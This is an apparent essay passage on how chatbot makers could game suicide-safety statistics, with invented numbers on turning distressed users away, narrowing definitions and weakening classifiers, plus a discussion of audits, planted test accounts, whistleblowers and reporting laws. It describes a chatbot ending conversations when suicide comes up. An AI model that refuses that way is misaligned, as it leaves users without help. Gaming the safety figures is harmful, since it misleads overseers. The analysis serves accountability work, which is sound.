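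The evidence that hospitals chose healthier patients is strong, because the heart attack patients showed no similar change. The evidence that more people died is weaker. The study covers only the first few years in two states, and hospitals may have responded better later. The improvements in New York may also be real, since a hospital can both treat its patients better and choose healthier ones.

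### Three ways to improve the numbers without helping anyone

A chatbot developer could turn distressed users away, narrow its definition of a signal, or detect fewer of the people who meet that definition. The table uses invented numbers for a chatbot with 10,000 users in danger and a classifier that finds 8,000 of them.

| What the developer does | Users it reports | Failure rate it reports | Effect on users |
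|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000 | 5% | None |
| Ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide | 4,000 | 1% | People lose help or hide what they feel |
| Counts only people who name a method | 2,400 | 2% | None |
| Makes the classifier less sensitive | 4,000 | 2% | None, unless safety features rely on the same classifier |

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to refusing a risky patient is giving a hotline number and ending the conversation. A lax standard would pass this response, and users who then learn to avoid the subject would no longer be counted. But some refusals are right. A study described by Associated Press (2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally declined to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide, such as requests for specific instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. A response standard should therefore accept a refusal to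 give instructions but count a refusal to talk about suicide as a failure.

The other two methods don't change any of the chatbot's replies. The failure rate falls because the remaining cases are the most obvious ones, which the chatbot handles best. A developer might also do any of these things in good faith, for instance by making a classifier less sensitive to reduce false alarms.

### The people who already read the chats

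In August 2025, OpenAI described a small team that reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. The company didn't refer self-harm cases to the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (2026) describes "a tiny group" that sifts through millions of messages and can't keep up. A former reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

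A backlog like this would distort any report that counted only cases reviewers had confirmed. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 conversations a week, reviewers have time to read 500, and half of the ones they read are real cases. The company would report 250 cases. If it hired enough reviewers to read 1,000, it would report 500, even though nothing had changed for users. Estimating the total from a random sample avoids this problem.

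Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. Measuring one signal every quarter would take about 7,600 hours a year, or four people working full time. They would need clinical training, which most of the contractors presumably lack, but cost is still a poor reason not to do it. Privacy is a stronger objection, though a company that lets contractors read chats to improve its product can't easily argue that reading a sample for safety statistics goes too far.

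### What auditors can check

An auditor can draw its own sample, have its own clinicians label it without seeing the company's labels, and recalculate the results. This would catch arithmetic errors, an unannounced change of method, or a sample that left out some users, but not a bad definition of harm. EY found Meta's figures fairly stated by Meta's own criteria, but those criteria excluded much of what upset the teenagers in Bejar's survey.

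Ordinary spot checks also work badly for rare signals. In the stratified sample described earlier, clinicians label about 54,000 unflagged users and find roughly 16 whom the classifier missed. These 16 account for a fifth of the estimated prevalence because each represents many others. If the company relabelled eight of them as harmless, the published share would fall from 0.15% to 0.135%. An auditor who reread a random 1,000 of the 54,000 would have only a 14% chance of finding any of the eight.

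Auditors should therefore concentrate on the unflagged users most likely to be in danger, and use their own classifier to find them. OpenAI already uses AI judges to search millions of conversations for faulty replies, including faults that users didn't seem to notice. An auditor could do something similar with another company's model, which is less likely to miss the same cases as OpenAI's.

The Digital Services Act requires very large services to have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks only the company's duties under the Act, so OpenAI could pass without anyone examining a figure on users in crisis. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

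### What researchers and testers can check

The same Act lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study risks such as harm to users' mental wellbeing. Researchers have already used public data to find inconsistencies in social networks' reports. But companies may not provide the data researchers request. In October 2025 the European Union accused Meta and TikTok of breaking the rules by not giving researchers access, as Platformer noted.

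Some of the most useful conversations for researchers are those of users who have died. The journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT and used it to help edit her suicide note before her death in February 2025. Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to deceased users' conversations, Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Researchers would then know the outcome, which a developer's own figures don't include. To learn which replies made a difference, they would also need similar conversations from users who survived, because a reply that appeared in most of the fatal cases might be just as common in the others. Families would have to consent, and some users may not have wanted their relatives to read what they wrote.

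Outsiders who can't get data can still test a chatbot with conversations they write themselves. Common Sense Media did this before rating ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, and it found failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Tests can also support a company's claims. An M.I.T. lab that had worked with OpenAI to study heavy users later found that a newer model did much better in simulated mental health crises, according to the New York Times article, which MIT Media Lab also carries.

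Such tests can't measure prevalence, but a regulator could use them to check a company's classifier. It would open 500 ordinary-looking accounts, write a week of messages on each while posing as a suicidal user, and later ask the company how many its classifier had flagged. If the company claimed a sensitivity of 80% but had flagged only 250, its true sensitivity for such conversations would be about 50%, give or take four points. This would expose a company that detects less than it claims, as long as the company can't recognise the test accounts and the messages resemble what real people write.

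Testers also need some protection from the companies they test. OpenAI subpoenaed six nonprofits that had criticised its corporate restructuring. Critics accused it of trying to silence the groups, while its strategy chief called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. A small charity that tested a chatbot through fake accounts could be in a weaker position than those nonprofits, because the company's terms may forbid such accounts.

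### What employees can reveal

Only insiders are likely to know about a figure that a company measured and decided not to publish. Facebook's shelved report and Instagram's survey both became public through internal documents. An employee can also reveal that a definition changed the week after a bad result, which an auditor who sees only the final method might miss.

Employees who speak out can lose their jobs. Three workers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but most companies would also treat unpublished harm figures as sensitive. An employee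 who revealed that a report left out a bad quarter could break the same kind of rule.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law, and breaking a promise to publish statistics may not be illegal. A reporting law could close this gap by letting staff take unpublished figures and internal discussions of method to a regulator, whatever their contracts say. It should not let them hand users' conversations to journalists. Even good protection only helps if someone inside the company knows about a problem and is willing to report it, so it can't replace routine checks.

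### Penalties for false reports

A fine deters false reporting only if it is large compared with what the company would gain from it. If a company expected a flattering figure to save it $50 million in lost customers and legal costs, and thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. By comparison, Germany fined Facebook €2 million. The penalty for filing nothing should be just as high, or companies with bad figures won't file. A company also can't be fined for a report that is true but selective, unless the law specifies what the report must contain.

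Investors may add to the pressure on companies to be candid. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over misleading statements, which would make publishing a false safety figure riskier. The threat of such lawsuits might also lead the company's lawyers to recommend publishing as little as possible.

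### The auditors promised for December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the auditors' job is "to monitor model safety". That could in principle include how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

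The details suggest it won't. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes controls on models' capabilities and alignment, and names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking as the risks. The external auditor assesses whether those controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board. None of this involves counting users in crisis or publishing the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

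The companies could still ask the new auditors to check their harm figures, and OpenAI could do so before it signs a contract. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. They could reasonably discuss a shared definition of suicidal planning at one of those meetings. But makers of companion apps, such as Character.AI, aren't part of the accord.

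### Making honesty less costly

The best way to stop penalising companies for candour is to give all large developers the same duties. If Google, Meta and xAI had to publish figures under the same definitions as OpenAI, and test their classifiers in the same way, OpenAI would no longer be the only company with an alarming number. Companies could reasonably object that their users differ. A companion app for lonely people will have a higher prevalence than a coding assistant, just as a hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. Comparing failure rates within each level of danger would help, but as with the surgeons, no adjustment can account for every difference. People who have been harmed might worry that a common minimum would become the most any company reveals. This is already true of California's yearly report, which may contain "only" what the law lists.

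Legislators could also go further than the American drug rule's clause on admissions of fault and keep the published totals out of trials altogether. Aviation offers a precedent, since plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports in suits for damages. Families would have good reason to resist if the protection extended to internal records, since the Raines' case draws on flags from OpenAI's own system. If it covered only the published totals, companies could rightly complain that lawyers would get the underlying data anyway, so the narrow version would probably make them only slightly more candid. It is still worth trying because it would take very little away from injured users.

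A third possibility is to send the details to a regulator and publish only totals. This would protect small groups of users and avoid revealing which phrases trigger a flag. Users may object that they would have to trust a regulator they can't check, as patients do with drug reports. Secrecy may also remove the pressure to improve. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog that reviewed the research on surgery report cards, concluded that the cards improve quality, and lead surgeons to select patients, only when the public can see them. Companies may also fear leaks. The failure rate, the classifier's error rates and every change of method should therefore be public, and only the breakdowns that could identify people or help someone evade detection should stay confidential.

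### Promises, industry standards and laws

| | Voluntary promise | Industry standard | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that choose to | Members | Every company the law covers |
| Common definitions | Unlikely | Yes, if members agree | Only if the law or a regulator sets them |
| Who can check | Anyone the company invites | Auditors that members pay | A regulator with power to demand records |
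| Cost of a missing report | Bad publicity | Possible expulsion | Fines or court orders |
| Time to correct a bad definition | Weeks | Months | Possibly years, if legislators have to act |
| Who bears the penalty for candour | The first company to publish | Members | All covered companies |

Companies can make voluntary promises more quickly than other commitments, but they can also drop them most easily. President Trump called the September accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but X stopped publishing full global reports for almost two years without breaking any such promise to a regulator. A company can still break consumer protection law by publishing a false voluntary report, but usually not by failing to publish one.

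An industry standard could solve the problem of definitions, because the people who build classifiers know best what they can measure consistently. But its members would all benefit from lenient definitions, and a company with bad results could leave. A legal duty to report is the best option for coverage, checking and penalties, but legislators can write the wrong statistic into law, as three states did with referrals. The most workable combination is a law that requires the report and lets a regulator set and revise the definitions, starting from industry standards. In the United States, the duty would also have to survive a free speech challenge.

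### How to spot a gamed report

Better replies shouldn't normally change how many people arrive in distress, so if prevalence and the failure rate both fall sharply in the same quarter, a reader should suspect a new definition, a less sensitive classifier or a chatbot that turns people away. Comparing the figures with those from the same quarter a year earlier would help rule out a seasonal change.

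State referral counts are flawed but provide another check. Suppose a company reports that the share of users with suicidal plans fell by half over a year, while its referrals per active user stayed the same. The chatbot was apparently still referring people at the same rate, so the fall probably came from how the company counted. If referrals also fell by half, the decline could be real, or detection may have become worse in both the reporting and referral systems. Only an independent sample or planted test accounts could show which.

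Readers should also look for how many true cases clinicians found among unflagged users. To detect a chatbot that avoids distressed users, they need the share of crisis conversations it ended and the share of those users who came back within a week. Some people stay away because they feel better, so a drop in returns matters most when it follows a change to the model.

Percentage improvements deserve particular suspicion because they can be calculated in different ways. In 2026 OpenAI announced that safe-response performance for suicide and self-harm had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. If 60% of replies were safe before, the new share could be 83% (39% more safe replies), 99% (39 percentage points more) or 76% (39% fewer unsafe replies).
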